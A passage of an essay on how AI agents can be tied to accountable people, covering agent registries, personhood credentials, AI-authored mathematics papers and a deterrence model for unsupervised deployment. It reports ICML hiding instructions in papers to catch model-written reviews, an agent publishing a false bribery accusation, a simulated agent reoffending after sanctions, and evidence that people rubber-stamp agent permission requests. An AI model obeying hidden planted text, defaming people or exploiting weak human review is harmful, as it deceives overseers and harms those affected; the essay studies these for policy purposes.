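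### Who would have to keep an agent traceable

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a principle called "traceable identity". Under this principle, each agent should have a unique identifier that others can verify, along with limited, temporary credentials that it can't pass to another agent. Others could then check who they are dealing with, trace an action afterwards and intervene if the agent malfunctions.

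Under the principle, cloud platforms should also tie an agent's credentials to a trusted computing environment, so that a thief who copies them can't use them elsewhere. This partly addresses the copying problem that Otsuka and colleagues raise. Model developers should announce major changes, such as further training, because what someone verified about the old model may not be true of the new one. Organisations need a policy on whether an agent's credentials expire, transfer or require fresh approval if the agent keeps running after the user who authorised it has logged out.

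These duties are guidance, and they suit companies that want to be traceable. A hobbyist who runs an agent at home is both its deployer and its operator, so the duty to maintain MJ Rathbun's identity records would have fallen on an operator who wanted to stay anonymous.

### Does any government require registration?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have a general requirement for people to register their AI agents. Estonia is probably closest to having an official register, but registration under its plan is voluntary.

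Estonia's prime minister announced the plan in June. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) says the plan is meant to let people use an agent without handing over their entire digital identity. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains that the aim is to extend the country's existing systems for identity and delegated authority to agents that act for people. It rejects the suggestion in some headlines that Estonia would give agents legal rights.

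Estonia's draft law would let a person register an "agent code", and the authorities could check the register to see on whose behalf an agent was acting. The government originally wanted to let both individuals and companies register, with several agents per person. By October it had narrowed the first phase to one agent per individual, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026).

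Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism calling the draft incomplete and contradictory. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that an agent would also need a way to log in and sign that was about as strong as a national ID card. Without one, somebody could presumably attach another person's agent code to their own agent, which is the third attack that Chan and colleagues describe. No ministry had approved the draft by the October deadline, but *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November. The bill still needs to pass parliament.

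China is considering a registration platform for agents. Three government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines on agents in May, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). In the translation in Coinlive's *China's first agent policy is introduced*, the guidelines propose to "explore the establishment" of such a platform. The Singapore Consensus describes them more strongly, as calling for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and compliance certificates. The newsletter Geopolitechs describes the proposal as planning for an internet where AI systems deal directly with one another. China is also developing national standards for agent identity codes, so a duty to register could come later.

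U.S. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). Such a registry could help people choose an agent, but it would do little about untrusted agents unless websites blocked them.

### Three ways to link an agent to a person

An identifier can lead to a public name, to a name that an issuer keeps private, or only to proof that some person is behind the agent. Suppose an agent falsely accuses a maintainer of taking bribes, as in the earlier example. The maintainer wants the post taken down, $20,000 for a lost contract, and a way to stop the operator from coming back with a new agent.

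If the operator has a **public name**, the maintainer can write to them that day and ask them to delete the post. If they refuse, the maintainer knows whom to sue, and other projects know whom to avoid. But people who want to harass the operator can find them too, which is why Shambaugh kept his clues about MJ Rathbun's operator to himself. A public name is also only useful if it is real, and most websites don't check.

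When an **issuer holds the operator's name**, the maintainer sees only an ID. The issuer might be the company that hosts the agent, a bank or a state register. It could forward a complaint or suspend the agent immediately without revealing the name. To get compensation, the maintainer would need the name. In the United States, they could sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the issuer to disclose it. Courts often require some evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask an anonymous speaker, which protects operators from people who only want revenge. But the process takes time and money, and may fail if the issuer is abroad.

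The third link is **proof of personhood**, which shows that a unique human is involved without showing who. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" of this type in 2024, and suggested using them to vouch for AI agents as well as people. A typical system would work like this:

1. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, for example by looking at a passport. It then gives them one, which contains a secret number, *s*.
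2. When the person or their agent visits a website, their phone calculates a pseudonym, *P* = *H*(*s*, website). *H* is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs but is practically impossible to reverse.
3. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of mathematics that convinces the website that *P* comes from a genuine credential without revealing *s*.

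A person always has the same pseudonym on a given website and a different one on every other website. If the system works properly, not even the issuer can connect a pseudonym to a name.

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues such a credential, World ID, to people who let a device photograph their irises. In 2026 it released AgentKit, which lets people link their agents to their World ID so that a website can tell a unique human is behind them.

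If GitHub required such a proof, it could ban the operator's pseudonym, and the operator could not return with a new agent and a new account. Projects could also enforce limits per person, such as Kilo Code's three open pull requests, even if someone ran 50 agents. But the maintainer could not recover the $20,000. Even if a court ordered GitHub to hand over everything it knew about the pseudonym, that might be only a string of characters. The ban also would not apply on other websites, because the operator would have a different pseudonym on each.

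Chan and colleagues note that proof of personhood doesn't identify AI systems, so it would not show which of the 50 agents had posted the accusation. It also doesn't show that the human read the post, because someone can link their agent to a personhood credential and then let it post unsupervised.

### The case against compulsory identifiers

Many contributors have good reasons to be anonymous. A developer might work on software for evading censorship in a country that punishes it, or might be hiding from a stalker. Even if the issuer of an agent's ID keeps the user's name private, the times and details of the agent's activity may reveal who runs it. Chan and colleagues also worry that hackers could steal the records, or that governments could force companies to hand them over. Websites could use IDs to track a long-running agent across the internet, as they do now with cookies, and learn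 a lot about its user.

Even if only agents needed identifiers and people could still contribute anonymously by hand, people who had never used an agent would lose some privacy. A website often can't tell an agent from a person, so to enforce the rule it would have to ask everyone without an agent ID to prove that they were human. Chan and colleagues suggest CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to detect bots, as an interim way to decide who must show an ID, but AI systems have become good at passing them.

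I think the right link between an agent and a person depends on what the agent does. For ordinary bug fixes, proof of personhood is probably enough, because a maintainer can reject a bad patch and block whoever sent it. For agents that spend money or publish claims about people, it seems justified for an issuer to hold the person's name, since anyone the agent harms may need compensation. Making the name public seems unnecessary in either case.

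Another objection is that operators can hire someone else to be the owner. Chan and colleagues compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, which is hard to prevent. Suppose people will rent out their personhood credentials for $20 each (an invented price), and a project allows three open pull requests per person. Someone who wants 500 open at once needs 167 credentials, which cost $3,340. That would put off most people trying to improve their résumés, but someone who wants to publish a single attack needs only one $20 credential.

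A hired owner takes a bigger risk if the issuer has their name on record, because the victim can find them and a court may ask who paid them. They may also be legally responsible, depending on what they knew and did. Some people will take the risk anyway because they are desperate or don't understand it, and suing them may achieve little.

Agents that run on downloadable models raise a different problem, because no company can refuse them an ID or switch them off. The usual answer is that websites can require an ID whatever model the agent uses. Chan and colleagues want people who run their own agents to have a simple way to get one, so that the rule doesn't lock them out or force them to use a big company's service. They suggest copying Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free HTTPS certificates. But Let's Encrypt only checks that applicants control a website, not who they are. IDs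 from a similar service for agents would not lead to a person unless the service also checked names or personhood, which would make it slower and more intrusive.

Finally, issuers would gain a lot of power. If every important website required an agent ID, an issuer could shut someone out by refusing or cancelling theirs. Its mistakes could also affect everyone. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates, and created false ones that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* asks how agent IDs could avoid the known problems of certificate issuers. Personhood credentials raise further concerns when the issuer collects biometric data, and Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting it there in 2024.

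Several competing issuers would help, as would a right to appeal when one refuses or cancels an ID. But issuers that can't compare records can't tell whether someone already has a credential from a competitor. With five issuers, one person could get five credentials and have 15 pull requests open instead of three. I would accept that to avoid having a single company or ministry decide who may run an agent.

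## Mathematics papers written by AI

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published mathematics that their AI models had produced, and put their own names on it. Anyone can find either company without a registry or a court order, so their papers help show what else readers need from whoever answers for an AI's work.

### A paper signed by Claude

On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper on GitHub with the byline "Claude, Anthropic". It settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades.

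A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin, and it is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. When a globe spins, for example, the points on its axis stay on the axis. A subspace is closed if no sequence of its points converges to a point outside it. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear operator has an invariant line. The problem asks about Hilbert space, which has infinitely many dimensions, and whether every bounded operator on it (one with a limit on how far it can stretch things) has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude's paper constructs a bounded operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no.

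Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the paper's proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude to improve the writing. The paper's byline names none of them. But unlike the overnight bug fix, the paper was not entirely an agent's work, because people judged it fit before it went out.

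### 722 manuscripts signed by OpenAI

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Each manuscript lists "OpenAI" as its author.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. It is unclear who first spotted the error. OpenAI attached a notice to each withdrawn paper explaining the gap and revised 14 other manuscripts.

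It is also unclear how many of the manuscripts anyone at OpenAI had read closely. If a careful reading takes a mathematician one week, reading all 722 would take one person about 14 years. The models spent an average of three hours on each result. OpenAI did warn readers that results without a formal check might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

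Before publication, people read the paper that lists a machine as an author, but they may not have read some of the manuscripts that list only a company.

### What a proof checker attests

Both companies also supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps or from the axioms, so acceptance means that the formal statement follows from those axioms. In Claude's case, the proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

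Anyone can run the check again, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic about this the way they would have to trust a programmer's sign-off on a patch. By 6 December an outside website, Go Check Yourself, had done so. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes rebuilding the proof from its source files and passing it through three checkers written in different programming languages. Using several checkers is a sensible precaution because Lean has had at least one bug in the part that is supposed to reject false proofs, and three separate programs are unlikely to share the same bug.

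This is better evidence that a theorem is true than a mathematician's signature. In 2023, two mathematicians separately posted papers arguing that every bounded operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. Both papers had a human author who could answer for them, but Claude's theorem contradicts both.

A dishonest contributor could still try to trick the checking software. For high-risk cases, Lean's manual recommends a tool called comparator. The recipient writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment. The tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the recipient's statement. This protects the recipient well if they wrote the right statement.

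### Is it the intended theorem?

No checker can tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*

when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the code as a statement, although nobody could ever prove it.

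A formal statement that is too easy to prove causes more trouble, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without nontrivial closed invariant subspaces on Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. If Claude's formal statement had allowed any Banach space, the checkers would have passed a result that mathematicians had known for about 40 years.

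The word "closed" matters just as much, because without it every operator would have an invariant subspace and the problem would be easy. For any operator *T* and any nonzero point *x*, the finite linear combinations of *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on form an invariant subspace, and they can never fill an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space. Go Check Yourself examined the definitions behind Claude's theorem and confirmed that they require a Hilbert space and closed subspaces.

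Anthropic acknowledges that no machine checks whether the formal and written versions match, and it lists the differences in a separate document. For instance, the Lean proof obtains the operator through a weaker kind of limit than the paper does, and one estimate has an extra factor of two. A person had to determine that these differences affect the proof more than the theorem itself.

Lean code released with a paper does not always check the paper's main theorem. About 45% of the manuscripts in OpenAI's release came with some Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn papers did. But Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code (13%), the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every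 main result.

Comparing the two versions can take a lot of work. Another company, Axiom, has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is so long that mathematicians call it the "enormous theorem". The formal statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

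Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objects more broadly in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that a certificate is a poor substitute for a sceptical reader, because mathematicians come to understand a theorem by trying to refute it. In Friedman's view, someone who accepts a theorem because Lean verified it is relying on authority. This is a good reason to keep reading proofs, but it casts little doubt on the theorems, and Friedman also believes results that Lean has verified.

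### Who gets the credit?

A proof can be correct and still use someone else's idea without acknowledgement. The paper acknowledges that Claude's proof drew on a construction from an OpenAI result of October, which Claude read on 5 November, nine days before it found the proof. OpenAI was working on hyperinvariant subspaces, the ones preserved by every operator that commutes with *T*. This was an easier problem, because an operator with no hyperinvariant subspace may still have an invariant one. OpenAI's construction kept its building blocks separate, while Claude linked copies of the same block with small perturbations.

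OpenAI was less careful in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that OpenAI amended the announcement to recognise the contribution of Spanish researchers, who said that the method was theirs. The proof checker could not have detected the missing credit, so the researchers had to notice it themselves, and they needed a company that could correct it.

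### Why publishers refuse AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes authorship rules that many medical journals follow. An author must meet all four of its conditions:

1. contribute substantially to the work;
2. help to draft or critically revise the paper;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for all of it, which includes making sure that someone investigates questions about its accuracy.

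The ICMJE says that chatbots cannot be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers in every field, gives a similar reason and adds that AI tools, as "non-legal entities", cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. arXiv, the website where most mathematicians post their papers before a journal accepts them, also tells authors not to list AI tools as co-authors. Each person who signs a paper there takes full responsibility for its contents, however the contents were produced.

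All three adopted these rules in 2023, and none appears to have started accepting AI authors by December 2026. Neither company broke the rules, because GitHub has no such rules.

The reason behind the rules applies to Claude. A model can find a mistake in its own proof and write a good correction, perhaps faster than a person could. But it can't withdraw the paper from Anthropic's GitHub page unless Anthropic lets it, and it loses nothing if the proof is wrong. Anthropic also has an obvious conflict of interest for someone to declare, since it sells Claude and the paper is good advertising.

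However, a strict reading of the ICMJE's conditions might leave the paper with no author. Claude did the work but can't be accountable for it. The researchers who confirmed the proof can be accountable, but they may not have contributed enough to qualify as authors. A generous editor might decide that checking the proof and improving the text was enough.

Putting only the researchers' names on the paper would create another problem, which OpenAI faced with the earlier results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A model had produced the arguments and people had prepared the manuscripts. According to Noqta, OpenAI said that claiming human authorship of the arguments would misrepresent how they came about. That seems right, because a byline normally both gives credit and assigns responsibility, and here the two belong to different parties.

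### Can a company's name do the same work?

Anthropic can supply most of what Claude lacks. It is a legal entity, so COPE's objections about copyright and conflicts of interest don't apply to it. It is also easy to find and has the staff to investigate a complaint.

Companies can also act faster than human authors and their publishers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* recounts, among other cases, what happened after three editors of an education journal published an editorial with nonexistent references in May 2026. Their names were on it and their publisher asked them for an explanation, but the retraction came only on 12 November. OpenAI withdrew its three manuscripts in a day. (A sign error is admittedly easier to establish than the origin of a false reference.)

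金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair. This commitment comes close to the ICMJE's fourth condition for authorship, which is agreeing to be accountable for the work.

But an error harms a company much less than it harms a person. In January 2013 the mathematicians Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that they had solved the invariant subspace problem, with the opposite answer to Claude's. Within days someone found a gap in the proof that the pair couldn't close. They withdrew the paper and promised not to announce such a result again until other specialists had reviewed the work. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would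 probably turn up. A company that can withdraw a few papers without much harm may prefer to publish first and let other people look for the mistakes.

Mathematicians may lose patience. The day after the release, a group of professional mathematicians campaigning to protect mathematics from AI complained that nobody had asked for this work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, shared the statement. OpenAI might care more about a boycott than about three withdrawals, because it relies on mathematicians to examine and use its results.

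A company's name also doesn't show whether anyone read the paper or whom to ask about it. Friedman considers it highly unusual for a company to be the author of a mathematics paper, and thinks OpenAI kept its mathematicians anonymous to show off its product. The ICMJE's rule for large research groups could be adapted. These groups may publish under a group name, but must identify the members who take responsibility as authors. Some medical journals, including *The BMJ*, also ask for a "guarantor", who accepts full responsibility for the work.

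For the Claude paper, an honest byline might credit Claude with the proof and name two researchers who had read it, compared it with the Lean statement and agreed to handle corrections. This would add almost no work for Anthropic, whose researchers had already done most of what it requires. Naming people would matter more for a less famous company, because anyone can register a business, sign papers in its name and close it when complaints arrive.

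OpenAI would have found the same rule much harder to follow for its October release. The company said that finding solutions to its earlier ten problems cost roughly $2,000 in total, which would not pay many mathematicians for a week of careful reading. If each of the 722 manuscripts had needed a named guarantor, OpenAI would have had to hire many readers or publish far fewer papers at once.

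## How well each arrangement deters unsupervised deployment

Ordinary operators face a smaller version of OpenAI's problem, because reading an agent's work takes time they could spend on something else. An arrangement deters unsupervised deployment if the consequences to the operator of skipping the reading outweigh the time saved.

### A simple model of deterrence

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, used economics to work out how best to fight crime. The main factors were the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and the size and form of the punishment. The same reasoning works for operators, even if they have committed no crime. An operator who cares only about money will review an agent's work if

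*p* × *q* × *L* > *S*

Here *p* is the chance that unreviewed work causes harm in a given month, and *q* is the chance that the victim traces the harm to the operator and wins a claim. *L* is what the operator then loses, and *S* is what they save each month by not reviewing. The formula resembles Learned Hand's test for carelessness, but it predicts what a selfish person would do rather than what a reasonable person would do, so it also accounts for the chance of getting away with it.

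Suppose that not reviewing saves $2,000 a month and carries a 2% monthly chance of a $100,000 harm. Assume for now that a review would always prevent the harm. These figures are only illustrative. The operator's expected cost of not reviewing is then:

| | Certain tracing | 10% chance of tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Operator can pay $100,000 | $2,000 a month | $200 a month |
| Operator has only $20,000 | $400 a month | $40 a month |

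Even a rich operator who can't hide only breaks even by reviewing. The others save money by not doing it.

Avoiding being traced and being unable to pay damages are different problems, though earlier writers treated them as one (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*). A court could in theory offset a 10% chance of tracing the person responsible by multiplying the damages by ten, but someone with only $20,000 loses the same $20,000 whether the order is for $100,000 or $1 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that people who cannot pay in full take too little care because they ignore any liability beyond what they own.

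Shavell also found that the problem is less severe under negligence law than under strict liability. Suppose the operator with $20,000 could read only the posts that name someone, which costs $300 a month and cuts the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, and that any harm is certain to be traced to the operator. Under strict liability, the reading lowers the operator's expected cost from $400 to $200, which doesn't justify spending $300. Under negligence law, an operator who takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the same $300 saves $400. This works only if a court can tell whether the operator read the posts.

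### Penalties and gates that act before any harm

The model leaves out reputation. A consultant who finds clients through open-source work could lose more from a public ban than from a lawsuit. The model also assumes that operators know the odds, but someone who has never heard of an agent harming anyone may not consider the risk.

A more important omission is gates, the checks that work must pass before a project or platform accepts it. With a 2% monthly chance of harm, an operator can expect one harmful incident about every four years, and any lawsuit would come later. But a project can close an unreviewed patch the afternoon it arrives, without knowing who the operator is or whether they have any money.

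When a requirement relies on an unchecked statement, a dishonest contributor can get past it with almost no effort. Suppose a form asks contributors to confirm that they have read their patch, which would take an hour. A dishonest contributor can tick the box in a second, or let the agent tick it, and the maintainer can't distinguish that tick from one made by someone who spent the hour reading.

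In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML tested whether reviewers who had explicitly agreed not to use language models kept that promise. The organisers hid instructions in the papers that a person wouldn't see but a model would follow, so that a review written by a model would contain certain phrases. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of reviewers who had broken their promise. The organisers could impose this penalty because they knew who the reviewers were and those reviewers had submitted papers of their own. A maintainer can't penalise a stranger in this way, and hidden instructions will work less well once people know to look for them.

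Another conference, ICLR, rejects papers whose authors used language models extensively without disclosing it. This rule gives authors a stronger reason to disclose AI use than the Linux kernel's disclosure tag did, because disclosure there mainly brought closer scrutiny from maintainers. The rule's effect still depends on the organisers detecting undisclosed use.

### The arrangements compared

The table applies the four questions from the start to each arrangement.

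| Arrangement | What must a person do before the agent acts? | Can anyone find that person? | What can they lose? | Does it reach someone unwilling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off | Certify their rights and, for the kernel, review the code; an agent can type the line | Only if the name is genuine | Standing in the project | No |
| Disclosure tag | Add a line of text | No | Very little | No |
| Written project rules | Often read, test and understand the work | Usually only an account | Access to the project | Only if maintainers notice |
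| Vouching and account limits | Earn approval, or send less work | Sometimes, through whoever vouched | Approval to contribute | Yes, unless they take over or build up a trusted account |
| Electronic-agent law | Nothing | Only with other evidence, such as a payment | The cost of the contract | Only if the other side can find them |
| Liability for harm | Nothing, though care may prevent a negligence claim | Only if the victim can trace them | Damages, up to what they own | Only if the victim can find them |
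| Delegation credential | Approve a task and its limits | Only if the issuer knows who they are | The agent's access | Only where a service requires it |
| Agent identifier with a private name | Register with an issuer | Yes, through the issuer | The agent's access and their own anonymity | Only where a service requires it |
| Proof of personhood | Obtain a credential once | No | Access to a particular site | Only where a site requires it, and people can rent credentials |
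| Authorship rules | Approve the paper and accept responsibility | Usually | Reputation and the publication | No, since they can publish elsewhere |

An operator can satisfy most of these arrangements without reading anything the agent produced. The kernel's duties, many project rules and the authorship rules do require reading, but it is hard to tell whether the person did it. The arrangements that constrain operators who don't want to comply let somebody else control access.

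### Four kinds of operator

Nobody appears to have measured whether any of these arrangements reduces unsupervised deployment, so most of the verdicts below are "inferred", meaning they follow from the model or from similar cases. "Measured" means somebody has counted what people did, and "untested" means too few people have used the arrangement to tell.

**A company** has money, customers and a public name, so liability and electronic-agent law should influence it more than they influence any other operator (inferred), particularly in California, where AB 316 stops it from blaming the agent. It can also adopt delegation credentials fairly easily because it already manages its employees' accounts (inferred).

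But a company that thinks unreviewed work is safe will still skip the review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives some support for that view. It found that developers at one company were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a change that added a feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than fixing unusually many mistakes. The study could not link a fix to the change that caused the bug.

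**A careful volunteer** already reads every patch, so a clear rule is probably enough (inferred). Projects with AI policies have more disclosure (measured, but the policies may not be the cause). Stricter arrangements are the greater danger, because someone fixing a bug for free may give up if they have to prove their identity or risk a $100,000 claim (inferred).

**A careless hobbyist** leaves an agent running overnight and has never opened a contribution guide. With $20,000 in savings and a 10% chance of being traced, they face an expected cost of only $40 a month and may not know they face any. Liability will hardly affect them (inferred), but a limit on open pull requests will, because the project can apply it whether or not they have heard of it (inferred).

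Having the agent ask for approval by default before it contacts strangers could also help. But users often turn such requests off, and a default that constantly interrupts them won't stay on for long. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users of its coding agent had either bypassed permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands (measured).

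**An operator who hides on purpose** has little to fear from a court. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how a user could hide behind a proxy or a shell company, or run an open model that needs no account. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that regulation may reduce law-abiding deployments without eliminating anonymous ones, especially if running an agent is cheap (inferred). Vouching can keep this operator's patches out of a project (inferred), and proof of personhood would make new accounts harder to get (untested). Neither would stop the operator from using a website they control to publish an attack.

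If nobody can find the operator, suspending the agent's account can stop it from acting, but there is little reason to expect the threat of another suspension to deter it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tried punishing agents in a simulated society. After a sanction, the median time to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on because it had been instructed to create conflict. These results were measured only in a simulation.

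### Signatures without review

If a rule requires a signature, operators will sign whether or not they have read the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that when a record contains only an approval, nobody can tell a real review from a rubber stamp.

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that kept asking for permission to run commands. When one request contained a clearly dangerous command, only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most of these requests with an automatic check, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Real users also approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those are probably for safe commands, so this figure doesn't by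 itself show carelessness.

People also miss mistakes they are trying to find. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to complete tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, yet they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many would presumably have attested to the code sincerely.

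Skill and time both mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, someone could check about 44 small tasks in an eight-hour day. An employee expected to approve 200 a day couldn't spend that long on most of them, so most of the approvals would be little more than signatures.

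That employee may end up in a moral crumple zone (Elish 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*), where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news reports mainly blamed the operators, who had made serious mistakes, including shutting off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

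The concept fits an employee with 200 patches to approve much better than it fits MJ Rathbun's operator. The employee would risk their income by slowing the agents down or refusing the job, while the operator was free to do either.

Higher stakes might make people check more carefully, but the evidence is mixed. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI. Half could win a bonus for accuracy, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only 75 pence and went to the top 10%, so this is weak evidence about the threat of losing a job or a lawsuit. Lack of effort may not have been the main problem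 either, since participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

Better displays may not solve this either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that an agent shows its user. In a study with 12 people, the new design helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

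*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. But data from real projects also suggest that people are checking less. Bodkin and colleagues found that in open-source AI projects, by mid-2026, a human other than the author had formally reviewed fewer than 30% of the merged pull requests from the busiest accounts. The figure was about 80% for other pull requests with no sign of AI use. The busiest accounts were those with at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter, whether or not they used AI.

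If a review catches only 40% of the harm, as these results suggest, spending $2,000 a month on reviews prevents $800 of expected damage, so an operator who had to pay for every harm would still save money by not reviewing. But the 40% figure comes from defects designed to be hard to spot, and a false accusation of bribery is much easier to notice.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about reviewing AI-written code. They said they valued clear statements of ownership, but gave more weight to their own reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving a change. The survey recorded reported preferences and did not observe anyone reviewing code.

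Testing some of the people who sign could give signatures more meaning. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for companies developing advanced AI, though nobody has tried them yet. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and question the people responsible, who could not use AI to answer. If nobody understood an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. To avoid creating scapegoats, the company could not discipline individuals for a failed audit. If staff didn't understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

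A software project could use a lighter version, in which maintainers pick one signed patch in ten at random, ask its contributor to explain it on a short call and ban anyone who plainly can't. Someone who sends 20 unread patches would have an 88% chance of getting at least one call. A careful volunteer who sends two patches a month would get a call about every five months. This is also untested, and the calls would be hard on people who are shy, anonymous or not fluent in the project's language.

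### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

Suppose GitHub accepted an agent's pull request only if it carried a delegation credential from an issuer that knew the operator's name. Operators would have a reason to get a credential, and a victim could ask a court to order the issuer to disclose the name. *How to Count AIs* compares this kind of tracing with rules that require banks to know their customers.

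If this raised the chance of tracing from 10% to 90%, a rich operator's expected cost would rise from $200 to $1,800 a month, close to the $2,000 saving. The careless hobbyist's expected cost would rise from $40 to only $360, because they still have only $20,000 to lose.

Compulsory insurance could close that gap. To cover a $100,000 harm that has a 90% chance of being traced, an insurer would need to charge at least $1,800 a month for an unsupervised agent. It could charge much less for a supervised one if it could tell which agents were supervised. Shavell showed that compulsory insurance leads people to take the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful they are. Otherwise it can make people less careful, because they pay the same premium whatever they do.

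An insurer can't easily check whether a hobbyist read a patch, but it could more easily check whether the agent's software holds every public post for approval or whether the agent's payment card has a $200 limit. Insurance would therefore probably encourage safe settings more than careful reading.

Compulsory insurance would also exclude some people who do no harm. Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that financial requirements may keep people with few assets out of an activity. A student who uses an agent to fix one bug a month shouldn't need a $100,000 policy. It seems better to require insurance only for agents that spend substantial sums or publish claims about people.

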